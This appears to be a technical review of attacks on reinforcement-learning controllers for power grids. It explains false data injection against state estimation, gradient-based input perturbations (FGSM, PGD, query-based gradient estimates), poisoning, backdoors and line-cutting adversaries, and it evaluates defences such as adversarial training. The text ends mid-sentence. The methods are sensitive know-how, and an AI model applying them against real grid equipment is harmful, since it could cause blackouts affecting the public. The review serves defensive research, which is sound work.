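# Security risks of reinforcement learning in power-grid control

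## How reinforcement learning controls a grid and where an attacker could reach it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by letting it act, usually in a simulator, and rewarding it when things go well. Engineers have proposed it for switching transmission lines, holding voltage steady, cutting off customers in an emergency (load shedding) and running microgrids, which are small networks of generators, batteries and loads that can operate apart from the main grid. An attacker could tamper with the measurements such a controller receives, the experience it learns from or the commands it sends. Some of this tampering would work against any automatic equipment on the grid, while some works only against a controller that learned its behaviour. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what grid controllers do.

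### Tasks and timescales

Control-room operators must meet three constraints at all times, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). Generation must match consumption, voltage must stay within a safe range, and no transmission line may carry more power than its materials can withstand. An overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground. If it disconnects, its power shifts at once onto the remaining lines and may overload them too, so a local fault can turn into a cascade of failures.

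Grid frequency shows how well supply and demand match. When demand exceeds supply, the generators on an interconnected grid slow down together and the frequency falls below its nominal value, 60 hertz in North America. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from NERC, which oversees grid reliability there, divides the response into layers. UCTE's *Policy 1* (2009), part of the operating handbook for continental Europe, has much the same sequence of primary, secondary and tertiary control. Voltage control works on different timescales. *Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems* (2022), a review by Chen, Qu and colleagues, separates the fast electronic devices from the slow mechanical ones.

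| Task | What acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow a fall in frequency | Inertia of spinning machines | 0–12 seconds |
| Stop the fall (primary control) | Generator governors, motors that draw less power | 10–60 seconds |
| Return frequency to nominal (secondary control) | Signals from the control room to power stations | 1–10 minutes |
| Restore reserves (tertiary control) | Rescheduled generation | 10 minutes to hours |
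| Hold voltage, fast devices | Inverters on solar panels and batteries | Within seconds |
| Hold voltage, slow devices | Transformer taps, capacitor banks | Hourly or daily |
| Relieve overloaded lines | Line switching, substation changes, changes in generation | Five-minute steps in the usual research simulator |

The time windows in the table are approximate. Primary control starts within the first few seconds, and the relays that shed load when frequency drops too far can act within fractions of a second. No human can review a decision that quickly, but there is often time for someone to review a suggestion to rearrange a substation.

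A controller's speed also determines where it gets its data. Control rooms collect measurements and send commands through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), and according to NERC most SCADA systems poll each data point every two to six seconds. A controller that acts much faster than this has to use local measurements or a dedicated link, so an attacker who wants to mislead it must compromise the device or the link, and access to the control room isn't enough.

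### The RL loop, with topology control as the example

At each time step $t$ the grid is in some state $s_t$. The controller receives an observation $o_t$, meaning whatever measurements reach it, and applies its policy $\pi$, the learned rule that turns an observation into an action: $a_t=\pi(o_t)$. The grid moves to a new state, and during training the controller also receives a reward $r_t$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total,

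$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The difference between $s_t$ and $o_t$ looks like a technicality, but an attack on the measurements lives entirely inside it. The grid stays as it was and only the observation changes.

Many methods work through Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the controller's estimate of the total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the policy picks the action with the highest one. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, corrects the estimate after every step:

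$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\left[r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')-Q(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Each update moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the highest estimated value in the next state. A false reward therefore directly changes the estimate, and later updates spread the error through the $\max$ term to the states that lead up to the corrupted one. Deep RL uses a neural network to replace the table of Q-values or to represent the policy itself, because a table would be far too large for a real grid.

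Topology control means changing how grid equipment is connected. Inside a substation, lines, generators and loads connect to conductors called busbars. Moving some of those connections to a second busbar splits the substation electrically in two, which changes how power flows across the network. Operators can also open or close whole lines. Both actions cost very little compared with paying a power station to change its output.

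Most RL work on the problem uses Grid2Op, the open-source simulator that the French grid operator RTE provides for its "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN) competitions. In Grid2Op the state includes the connections at every substation, the flow on every line, and all generation and consumption. The key quantity is the line loading $\rho$, the flow on a line divided by its thermal limit. An action can split a substation, switch a line, change a generator's output or use a battery. By default the agent can change one substation and one line per step, and must then wait out a cooldown before changing the same one again. A line that stays above $\rho=1$ for too long disconnects automatically, and the run ends in failure if any load or generator is disconnected. The designer chooses a reward that reflects these constraints, such as one that falls as the most heavily loaded line nears its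 limit.

Competition agents seldom rely on the neural network alone. Van der Sar and colleagues trace two other practices back to one of the winning entries of 2019. First, the agent does nothing while every line's loading stays below an activation threshold. Second, it runs the few best candidate actions through the simulator and takes the one with the best result. A false reading that understates the loading on a line can therefore keep the agent idle, and a simulation that starts from false readings tests the actions on a grid state that differs from the real one.

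### Why engineers want it

Chen and colleagues concede that existing controllers mostly work "just fine", and they base their case for RL on the future grid. Distribution networks, the lower-voltage grids that serve homes and businesses, often lack accurate models. Solar output and car charging are hard to predict, and the number of devices to coordinate keeps growing. "Model-free" RL doesn't need the grid's equations, because it learns from operating records or from a detailed simulator that would be too complex to use directly for designing a controller.

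Topology control also involves many possible actions, about 65,000 on the 36-substation competition grid. Choosing among all configurations with the full power-flow equations is NP-hard, so in practice exact methods become too slow as the grid grows. A neural network does its heavy computing during training and can then produce an action in one quick pass.

RL can bring large gains in simulation. Chen and colleagues cite tests on a 39-bus model of the New England grid (a bus is a node of the network) in which cooperating RL controllers cut the average control error by 50.5% compared with a well-tuned conventional controller. Results for topology control are more mixed. An RL agent won the 2022 L2RPN competition, but second place went to a brute-force search combined with a conventional optimiser, from a team that had tried RL and got no better results. The third-placed agent used no learning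 either. A utility that can get most of the benefit by searching a short list of known actions has less reason to expose itself to the attacks that training makes possible.

### From the sensor to the policy and back

Suppose the power flowing on a transmission line rises. A meter at the substation registers the change, SCADA carries the reading to the control room, and there it becomes one entry in a long list of measurements, all slightly noisy and taken at slightly different moments. State estimation turns that list into a single consistent picture. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe it as a best estimate of the grid's state from meter readings and a model of the power system. In a simplified linear form,

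$$z=Hx+e,$$

where $z$ holds the readings, $x$ the unknown state, $H$ the grid's layout and line properties, and $e$ the measurement error. The estimator finds the $\hat{x}$ that best fits the readings. Since there are more readings than unknowns, they check one another, and bad-data detection exploits this by testing the size of the mismatch $z-H\hat{x}$. A large mismatch means that some meter disagrees with the rest. Much depends on the result: a lecture diagram by Kundur, in *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, places state estimation among the control-room functions that analyse possible failures and choose preventive or emergency action.

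The weak point is that the test measures agreement, and readings can agree with one another while all being false. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the grid's configuration can put arbitrary errors into certain state variables without setting off the existing tests. The algebra is short. If the attacker adds $Hc$ to the readings, for any vector $c$, the estimate moves by exactly $c$ and the mismatch doesn't change:

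$$(z+Hc)-H(\hat{x}+c)=z-H\hat{x}.$$

This attack is called false data injection. The attacker must know $H$ and control every meter whose reading $Hc$ changes, and some of those meters are inside guarded substations. *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), the longer version of the work, demonstrates the attacks in simulation on standard IEEE test grids and discusses the real-world constraints that limit them. The result shows that the attacks can get past the test, but not that they are easy to carry out.

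After the estimator, the data pass to the policy as its observation. An attacker already inside the control-room network could alter the data here, and the altered data would not face another bad-data test unless the operator had added one. Many proposed RL controllers don't have even the first test. A voltage controller on an inverter or in a microgrid may read its own sensors directly, without state estimation. Zhang (2026) notes in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* that monitoring devices on distribution networks can be sparse, and warns that conditions outside the training data can lead a neural-network controller to confident but unsafe actions.

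An attacker can make the policy act badly with a small, calculated change to its input, called an adversarial perturbation. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), for example, models the perturbation as an addition to the observed state, bounded in size and computed from gradients.

The policy's chosen action goes, perhaps after a human approves it, to the energy management system, which, according to NERC, is meant to keep operators aware of the grid's condition and let them control devices remotely. SCADA then carries the command to a breaker or a power station. An attacker with write access to this path can replace the command without having to fool the policy. The subtler attacks on measurements therefore make most sense for an attacker who can reach sensors but not commands, or who wants the harmful order to come from the legitimate controller. Replacing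 commands can also distort what the controller learns. "The Faults in Our π*s" (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), an early survey of attacks on deep RL, points out that a controller that is still learning will record the consequences of the substituted action as though they followed from its own.

Some designs split the job among several controllers that each act on local measurements, and in a few of these designs the controllers also exchange messages. An attacker could alter those messages too, but would need access to the communication network or to one of the participating devices.

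### Attacks on training and on the stored model

Utilities generally won't let a poorly trained controller learn on a live grid, so developers train it in a simulator or on records from existing controllers. An attacker could target whichever they use by getting into a developer's computers, a data archive or a software supplier, rather than a substation. This could happen months before the controller goes into service.

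Poisoning means corrupting the data or rewards from which a controller learns. Behzadan and Munir distinguish inserting false experiences from modifying real ones, and they list the reward signal and the stored experience as separate points of attack. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes a simple attack in wireless communications. The attacker waits until the controller is performing well and then flips the sign of its reward or scales it down, which teaches the controller that good actions are harmful. This attacker must know the learning algorithm and the structure of the task. On a grid, someone who could edit the simulator could get a similar effect by giving a line the wrong thermal limit. The policy would then learn correct control for a grid that differs from the real one. A backdoor plants behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so ordinary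 testing may never find it.

The finished policy is a file of parameters stored on a device, and an intruder could replace or edit it. An attacker with physical access could use the cruder method of disturbing the hardware so that it miscomputes. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who holds a device that learns while it operates. The attacker injects faults either during training, to corrupt what the device learns, or afterwards, to control which action it selects. The study focuses on robots and vehicles, but controllers in unattended substations or on customers' premises would raise the same concern. An attacker could also steal the policy, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, cites work on stealing trained models. A stolen copy does no damage by itself, but the thief can use it to prepare other attacks.

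### What is new and what is not

False measurements mislead controllers with no learning in them at all. Automatic generation control, the standard software for secondary frequency control, works from a number called the area control error (ACE). Leaving out small corrections,

$$\text{ACE}=(\text{actual}-\text{scheduled interchange})-10B\,(\text{actual}-\text{scheduled frequency}),$$

where interchange is the net flow to neighbouring areas, with imports negative, and $B$ is the area's agreed contribution to frequency support. NERC works through an area with $B=-50$ megawatts per 0.1 hertz that has bought 300 megawatts, is receiving 310, and sees a frequency of 60.01 hertz. Its ACE is $-10+5=-5$, so it should generate 5 megawatts more. Now let a false reading put the inflow at 290. The ACE becomes $10+5=+15$, and the same software calls for 15 megawatts less. The attacker has reversed the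 response without touching anything that learned.

That error is predictable because the output shifts in proportion to the input, so anyone with the formula can work out the worst case. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value is less predictable. When two actions score almost equally, a tiny change in one measurement can switch which one the policy picks, and the two may be completely different operations, such as splitting a substation and doing nothing. Relays also have thresholds, but engineers set them and can look them up, whereas a neural network's decision boundaries are implicit in its parameters and not listed anywhere.

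RL makes an old attack harder to bound and adds attacks that have no close counterpart elsewhere. Poisoned rewards, corrupted experience and planted triggers work only against a controller that was trained. An intruder can change the settings of a conventional controller, but the owner can compare those settings with the design documents. A trained network has no such documents, so the owner can at best confirm that the file is the one the developer delivered. That check doesn't help if the tampering happened before delivery.

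Training a controller for safety does not by itself protect it from attack, because a policy that is provably safe on true observations can still cause harm on false ones. Behzadan and Munir distinguish safe RL, which tries to stop a controller from learning to break rules, from security, which assumes someone is working against it.

### What the attacker knows

Results in this field depend heavily on how much knowledge the experimenters assume the attacker has. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows enough about the policy, including its internal parameters, to calculate harmful inputs precisely. In a black-box attack, the policy's internals are hidden. Knowledge of the grid is separate from knowledge of the policy, so an attacker might have detailed network plans but know nothing about the policy, or the reverse.

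The term "black-box" covers attackers with widely varying levels of access. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers two. One can read and alter the observations of a team of controllers, much like someone intercepting traffic on a network. The other, weaker attacker can alter the observations but not read them. Neither can query the controllers or access their policies, actions, rewards or training environment.

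Keeping a policy's parameters secret offers limited protection, because an attacker who can train a substitute policy on the same task can calculate perturbations against the substitute and use them on the real target. In video-game experiments that Behzadan and Munir review, more than 70% of such perturbations carried over between two policies trained with the same method. In other game experiments, tampering with only 25% of observations, at moments when the choice of action mattered most, did as much damage as tampering with all of them. These are old results from Atari games, and a grid is a different setting, where physical limits constrain which readings look plausible. Still, they are evidence against any defence that relies on keeping the policy secret or on noticing a steady stream of false data.

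### RL as the attacker's tool

Much of the literature on RL and grid security concerns attackers or defenders who use RL themselves, rather than attacks on RL controllers. Mohamed and Kundur (2023), in *On the Use of Reinforcement Learning*, trained an RL agent to attack conventional frequency control in simulation. The agent started with no knowledge of the system and observed only the frequency and its rate of change. It could falsify frequency readings, generation commands or measurements of power exchanged with neighbours, or switch loads on and off. Its goal was to push the frequency far enough that protective relays would disconnect generators. Because the target had no learned policy, the work is evidence of weaknesses in ordinary control loops. However, the entry points it lists also apply to RL controllers: insecure legacy networks, open protocols, malware in emails or on USB sticks,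 compromised suppliers and disgruntled insiders.

*ROAM* (2026) uses RL to train both the attacker and the defenders. The defenders use a moving-target defence, which keeps changing the system so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. On a 14-bus test grid, one measure of a defender's performance was 2.6 times worse against the RL-trained attacker than in the earlier evaluation. The experiment is mainly about RL as a tool, but a utility that relied on such a defender would have one more learned policy to protect.

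## False measurements given to voltage, topology and emergency controllers

Most random errors of a few percent in a controller's readings do little harm, so an attacker limited to changes that small has to know which readings to change and in which direction. Researchers find the harmful errors using gradients, which are also used to train neural networks. Since 2021 they have used this method in simulation against RL controllers for voltage, topology and emergency load shedding.

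### How a gradient finds the harmful error

A gradient tells you how fast a number changes as each of its inputs changes. Take an invented controller with a single input, the loading $\rho$ of one line, and a score

$$f(\rho)=20\,(\rho-0.95).$$

The controller switches to relieve the line when the score is positive and otherwise does nothing. At a true loading of 0.98, the score is $+0.6$, so it switches. If the reading is 5% too low, at 0.931, the score falls to $-0.38$ and the controller does nothing, although the line is still running at 98% of its limit. The gradient of the score with respect to the reading is 20, so each drop of 0.01 in the reading lowers the score by 0.2. An attacker who knows this can calculate that an error of just over 3% would have been enough to prevent the switch.

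The gradient becomes useful when a policy reads hundreds of values rather than one. Suppose a second invented score depends on 100 readings, each with a slope of either $+1$ or $-1$. Random errors of 0.01 in every reading mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.1. If the attacker instead pushes each reading by the same 0.01 in the direction its slope indicates, the errors add up and move the score by 1.0, ten times as far.

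The one-step version of the attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does this in a single calculation:

$$\tilde{s}=s+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s)\big).$$

Here $s$ holds the true readings, $\tilde{s}$ the false ones, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker allows in any reading. $L$ is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as the distance between the policy's output and the correct action. The formula keeps only the sign of each slope, so every reading that affects $L$ moves by the full $\epsilon$.

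A neural network's output curves, which makes the gradient reliable only close to the point where the attacker computed it. The repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$s^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(s^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s^{(k)})\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ keeps each reading within $\epsilon$ of its true value. The bound is the same as before, but the attacker usually finds a more damaging combination of errors.

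Both formulas seem to require the policy's internal parameters. In fact an attacker can estimate the gradient from outside by nudging one reading up and down and comparing the outputs:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}\approx\frac{L(s+h\,e_i)-L(s-h\,e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ selects reading $i$ and $h$ is a small number. For the single-line controller, trying 0.99 and 0.97 gives scores of 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives 20, the correct slope, without any look at the formula. The estimate can be crude, since only its sign matters. It does cost two queries per reading at every step, and that becomes important when one asks who could really do this.

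### Voltage and topology controllers with readings 5% off

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who can see the readings and query the policy, but who does not know the policy's parameters, has no model of the grid and cannot touch any equipment.

They tried two tasks. In the voltage task, the controller sets the output of generators and batteries, and loses reward for wasted energy, overloaded lines and out-of-range voltages. They trained policies with two standard RL methods, PPO and A2C, on a 6-bus toy grid and on a 39-bus test grid with real-world data. They also ran a model predictive controller, a conventional design that plans ahead using simplified grid equations. In the topology task, a network that estimates Q-values chooses line and substation changes in the L2RPN environment.

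The false readings differed from the true ones by at most 5% on a normalised scale. As a benchmark, the team added random noise of that size. Their "action distortion" attack looks for the error $\delta$ that moves the policy's output furthest from what it would have been,

$$\max_{\delta}\; d\big(\pi(s+\delta),\,\pi(s)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two outputs. "State manipulation" aims at a physical result instead, such as loading a chosen line up to its limit.

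| Average reward (higher is better) | No attack | Random noise | Action distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage, 39 buses, conventional controller | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| Voltage, 39 buses, RL (PPO) | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| Voltage, 39 buses, RL (A2C) | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| Topology, L2RPN, RL | 202.38 | 168.8 | 42.14 |

The comparison with the conventional controller is the most useful part, because few experiments include one. False readings increased that controller's penalty by about 70%, while the penalties of the RL policies grew more than fivefold. On the 6-bus grid, the conventional controller hardly changed, going from −0.67 to −0.73, while PPO went from −0.13 to −5.91. The learned policies therefore seem to have a weakness beyond the one any controller has when its data are wrong. Small differences in the table mean little, though. For example, random noise apparently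 improved PPO's average on the larger grid, which is more likely to be chance than a benefit.

On the 6-bus grid, false readings from state manipulation led the PPO policy to charge a battery during peak demand, and the line feeding the battery was overloaded for more than 8 of the 24 hours in the test.

In the topology task, action distortion cut the average reward by 79% (the paper rounds this to "over 75%"), but the agent was weak to begin with. It survived about 18 steps on average without an attack, which is an hour and a half if each step lasts the usual five minutes, and about 5 steps under attack. The standard deviation of survival time without an attack was 138 steps, so a few long runs must account for much of the average. The experiment shows that a network trained in the ordinary way can fail under small errors, but it didn't measure how much a good competition agent would lose,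 particularly one that simulates its candidate actions before choosing.

Chen, Arnold and colleagues also found that the Q-values of the topology agent's best few actions were very similar, which makes topology control easy to attack. In voltage control, the attack changed some of the policy's outputs a lot but hardly affected the real power it requested at two of the generator buses. Nobody designed those two outputs to be robust, and the paper leaves open whether an engineer could do so on purpose.

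### Critical moments, and whether a 10% error goes unnoticed

An attacker does better to wait for a moment when two actions have nearly equal Q-values than to strike when the values are far apart. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, studied this kind of selectivity on a 14-bus and a 118-bus grid. They constructed perturbations to minimise the performance of RL topology controllers and proposed several "vulnerability indices" to characterise the perturbations that cause malfunctions. The controllers' performance suffered especially when one of the indices was abnormal.

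In the review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) put the loss under the critical perturbation at 32.1% and add that the attack might leave the network isolated. This is less than the 79% above, but the two figures can't be used to rank the attacks because the tasks, agents and rewards differ. The attackers also differed. Chen, Arnold and colleagues point out that the attack by Zheng's team requires full access to the policy's weights.

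An attack limited to critical moments leaves little for an alarm to detect. But an operator, like an attacker, can compute a vulnerability index, and could seek an independent check whenever the index is high.

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) use perturbation agents, programs that alter what a controller sees, and limit their adversarial changes to 10%. They credit this figure to Zheng and colleagues, who, according to the paper, stated that state estimation with the full (AC) power-flow equations cannot detect perturbations up to that size.

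As a general rule this can't be right, because bad-data detection responds to the pattern of the errors as well as their size. In the simplified linear model, adding an error $\delta$ to the readings changes the mismatch by

$$\Delta r=\big(I-H(H^{\top}H)^{-1}H^{\top}\big)\,\delta .$$

The right-hand side is zero for the consistent errors $Hc$ of false data injection. Any other error pattern changes the mismatch in proportion to $\delta$, and the test will catch the error once it is large enough to distinguish from ordinary meter noise.

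Suppose two meters at opposite ends of a short line both read 100 megawatts, each with a typical error of 1 megawatt, and an attacker lowers one reading by 10%, to 90. The best estimate is now 95, and each meter differs from it by 5 megawatts, five times the typical error. The usual test adds the squares, $25+25=50$, and rejects the data because the sum is well above the cutoff of about 6.6 (for one false alarm in a hundred). If the attacker lowered both readings by 10%, the meters would agree, but the flow on the line would no longer match the other flows and loads at the two substations, so the attacker would have to change those readings too.

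The gradient methods above ignore the grid's physical constraints. They push each reading in whichever direction harms the policy, so the result will rarely be a possible state of the grid. Zhang and colleagues stress that perturbations have to follow the power-flow model to get past bad-data detection. An attacker can ensure this by projecting each candidate perturbation onto the set consistent with that model, but they warn that this takes a lot of computing and may be too slow for real-time data. Their review also describes work in which some operating points were immune, because no perturbation that respected the physical constraints could change the targeted model's output.

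Attackers can design large errors that evade detection. The same review describes an optimised attack on a neural-network version of state estimation in which more than 80% of attempts went undetected and the estimates were off by more than 10%. *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) includes physical constraints when assessing an RL controller that schedules generation so that the grid can survive the loss of a component. So 10% may be a fair limit for a grid with few or noisy meters, but a study that adopts it still has to show that its false readings evade detection.

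State estimation cannot check all of a controller's inputs. According to the review, the topology controller that Zheng's team attacked also received thermal limits and timestamps. These come from databases and clocks, and there are no redundant meters to check them against.

### Emergency load shedding

Voltage may stay low even after protective equipment has cleared a severe fault. Quickly disconnecting some customers lets it recover, but disconnecting too few risks a wider collapse, and disconnecting too many causes unnecessary blackouts. Wan, Zeng and Sun (2022), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, describe their work as the first full study of attacks on RL controllers that make this decision.

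The controller runs on a simulated 39-bus grid. It reads the voltage at four buses and the share of load still connected at three of them, along with a short history of both. At each step it decides how much load to shed at those three buses, either in blocks of 20% or as any amount up to 50%. The reward includes a large penalty if voltage has not returned to 95% of its nominal value within four seconds after the fault ends.

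Ordinary gradient attacks try to make the policy choose an action other than the correct one. Wan's team chose errors that push the policy towards a specific action, shedding no load, and called these attacks "recovery-targeted". Of the five they built, three come from the FGSM family and change many inputs slightly, and two change as few inputs as possible. The targeted attacks changed the inputs by the same average amount as five ordinary ones.

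Without an attack, a policy trained by a method called SAC earned an average reward of about −2,300, and voltage was below the required recovery curve 0.7% of the time. When attackers had full access to the policy, the ordinary attacks lowered the reward to between −5,700 and −9,500 but raised the time below the curve only to 0.9%, presumably because the controller was shedding load wastefully while the voltage still recovered. The recovery-targeted attacks lowered the reward to between −17,200 and −27,200, and voltage was too low 27% to 39% of the time. Someone testing this controller with only ordinary attacks would have concluded that voltage recovery was safe.

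Wan's team then tested the false readings calculated against the SAC policy on two policies the attacker had no access to. Penalties rose by an average factor of 8.5 for a policy trained with DQN (a deep version of Q-learning) and 3.7 for one trained with PPO. The time below the recovery curve rose by about 27 and 15 percentage points, respectively. Keeping the parameters secret therefore reduced the damage somewhat but did not prevent it. However, all three policies had learned the same task in the same simulator, and a real attacker's simulation of the grid would be less exact.

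The proposed defence uses the short history of observations. Readings a fraction of a second apart should be similar, and an attacker gains most by altering the newest one because it influences the decision most. The defence therefore finds the past observation that differs most from the newest, assuming it is probably closest to the truth. One version replaces the newest observation with that older one, and the other swaps the two.

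| Share of time below the recovery curve, SAC policy | No defence | Copying | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| One-step, recovery-targeted | 26.9% | 0.7% | 14.3% |
| Repeated, recovery-targeted | 39.4% | 15.9% | 3.2% |
| Repeated with momentum, recovery-targeted | 36.9% | 13.2% | 14.5% |
| Few inputs changed, recovery-targeted | 36.2% | 8.2% | 17.6% |
| Few inputs changed, with momentum, recovery-targeted | 36.1% | 8.3% | 17.7% |

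("Momentum" here means that each step of the attack also uses the gradients from earlier steps.)

Both versions of the defence help a lot and reduce the reward by only about 5% when there is no attack. Copying works better against four of the attacks, but swapping works much better against the plain repeated attack. In a separate test, copying at every step kept the low-voltage share under 5%. But 5% is still several times the normal level, and this equipment exists to work in brief, rare emergencies. Wan's team considered an attacker who knows about the defence and spreads the changes evenly over the history. They expect this attack to be much weaker and give reasons, but they report no test of it.

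The four-second limit rules out human review, because the voltage would recover or be past saving before an operator could read an alarm and assess it. At the usual SCADA polling rate, the operator might see one new voltage reading before the deadline, or none, and that reading could also be false. Any check on an emergency controller has to be automatic and fast, and people can influence the controller's decisions only beforehand, when they set its limits.

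### Training a controller under attack

The most common reply to adversarial perturbations is adversarial training: attack the policy while it is still learning, so that it also collects rewards and penalties for what it does with false readings. In idealised form, training looks for the policy with the best result under the worst permitted errors,

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\|\delta_t\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],\qquad a_t=\pi(s_t+\delta_t).$$

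Developers cannot solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so they approximate it with FGSM or PGD. The resulting policy is robust to the errors those methods can find, within the bound the developers chose. Researchers also apply this idea to other disturbances. For example, *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) trains L2RPN agents against a learned opponent that disconnects power lines.

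*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, March 2026) tests a controller against false voltage readings on one network, the IEEE 123-bus distribution grid with 20 added solar installations. The controller sets solar inverters, capacitor banks, transformer taps and batteries once an hour to keep every voltage within 5% of nominal and limit losses. The attacker knows the whole policy and can falsify voltage readings by up to 0.1.

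For most of the training, false readings appeared with a probability of one half. They stayed out of the first 1,000 of 9,000 episodes, since strong attacks at the very start can stop a policy from learning its basic job. During an attack, the update of the Q-values uses the falsified next state $s'_{\text{adv}}$ in place of the true one:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;\text{towards}\;\; r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_{\text{adv}},a').$$

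The policy therefore learns the value of an action when the next reading may be false. Chung and Zhang trained one policy without attacks, one with FGSM attacks and one with PGD attacks, then attacked all three over 50 simulated days. In the table, a violation is one bus outside its voltage range for one hourly step.

| Training | Reward, no attack | Under FGSM: reward, violations | Under PGD: reward, violations |
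|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | −7.11 | −23.34, 3,000 | −19.96, 5,437 |
| With FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43, 0 | −10.35, 257 |
| With PGD | −6.73 | −9.16, 0 | −8.49, 0 |

The policy trained without attacks had 650 violations even when it was not attacked. PGD raised that number more than eightfold. It used smaller errors than FGSM, with 44% of its false readings reaching the maximum size compared with 92%. FGSM reduced the policy's reward more but caused fewer violations, another sign that reward is a poor measure of physical damage. A utility should probably ask for the number of violations as well as the reward.

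Training with PGD removed every violation under both attacks. Training with FGSM did so only under FGSM, so a policy trained against a weak attack can still fail under a stronger one. Robustness required some extra equipment use. The PGD-trained policy operated devices 8.7 times per step under FGSM and 6.2 times under PGD, and frequent switching wears out taps and capacitor switches.

Both adversarially trained policies also did slightly better than the ordinary one when there was no attack. Chung and Zhang suggest that the attacks forced the policies to explore more. They also report that the ordinary policy learned more slowly. It may have needed more training, in which case the table overstates how fragile a well-trained ordinary policy would be.

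On the paper's voltage scale, where 1.0 is nominal, an error of 0.1 can make a nominal voltage look like 0.90 or 1.10, outside the permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05. Errors that large would also mislead a conventional voltage controller, but the study doesn't include one for comparison. A robust policy that copes with them is impressive, provided that the false readings could have reached it.

Both attacks in the test use gradients and falsify only voltages. Chung and Zhang did not test false battery levels or device positions, errors larger than those used in training, or an attacker who plans over several hours and accepts a small effect now for a bigger one at the evening peak. They describe PGD as the strongest first-order gradient attack, and PGD training may well protect against weaker attacks of that type. There is no reason to expect it to protect against replaced commands or corrupted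 training data.

### Could anyone get this access?

Tjhay and colleagues argue that an RL controller's measurements are a greater security concern than its rewards, model or commands. Rewards and models are kept in secure IT systems, where the utility can restore or retrain them, and commands pass through operational technology with high security standards. They add that attackers know little about the network's topology, which makes attacks on commands less effective.

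The ranking is reasonable, but parts of the argument also apply to measurement attacks. Readings and commands often travel over the same SCADA links, so an intruder who can rewrite readings may be close to being able to send commands. An attacker who doesn't know the topology also can't compute false readings that agree with one another, so this ignorance would hinder a careful measurement attack at least as much as a forged command.

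Chen, Arnold and colleagues call their setting realistic because the attacker "only needs query access" and can observe public grid data, but query access is a demanding requirement. Estimating one gradient for a policy with 500 inputs takes 1,000 queries, and the attacker needs a new estimate for each step. They report finding an attack in under half a second, but with a policy that responds immediately. A controller in a utility's control room takes its input from the utility's own systems and doesn't accept outside queries, so the attacker would need a copy of the policy to experiment on. Getting a copy of a control-room agent would require theft or an insider, whereas anyone might be able to buy an inverter with a built-in policy. An attacker with a copy may also be able to extract its parameters, in which case the attack is effectively no longer black-box.

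The number of meters is also an obstacle for attackers. In image recognition an attacker can alter every pixel, but Zhang and colleagues point out that grid sensors are spread over many substations and no attacker can expect to control them all. The 2026 voltage attack, which had access to every voltage on a 123-bus network, is therefore the least realistic of these if the attacker has to compromise meters one by one. It is plausible only for someone inside the system that collects the readings. The review considers load data an easier target because they originate on customers' premises.

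Emergency control needs few readings, only seven quantities in Wan's experiment, but the attacker must replace them within fractions of a second, during a fault that may come months after the break-in. This requires malware already installed in the measuring device or on its link, with a substitute policy prepared in advance. If the same malware could reach the load-shedding relay, it could block the command directly, without using gradients.

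Someone who has a copy of the policy, knows the grid's layout and controls the point where readings are collected could carry out most of these attacks. An employee or a compromised supplier is much more likely to meet these conditions than a stranger on the internet.

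## Line cuts aimed at competition-winning transmission controllers

A controller with accurate measurements can still fail if an attacker cuts transmission lines. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) measured how much damage an attacker could do by choosing well which lines to cut. They trained one RL agent to disconnect lines in Grid2Op so that another agent, the winner of an L2RPN competition, would fail to keep the grid running.

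### How the adversary learns

The controller's policy $\pi$ stays fixed throughout the attack. The adversary has its own policy $\pi'$, sees the same grid state, and can cut one line from a list. Its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed, so training looks for

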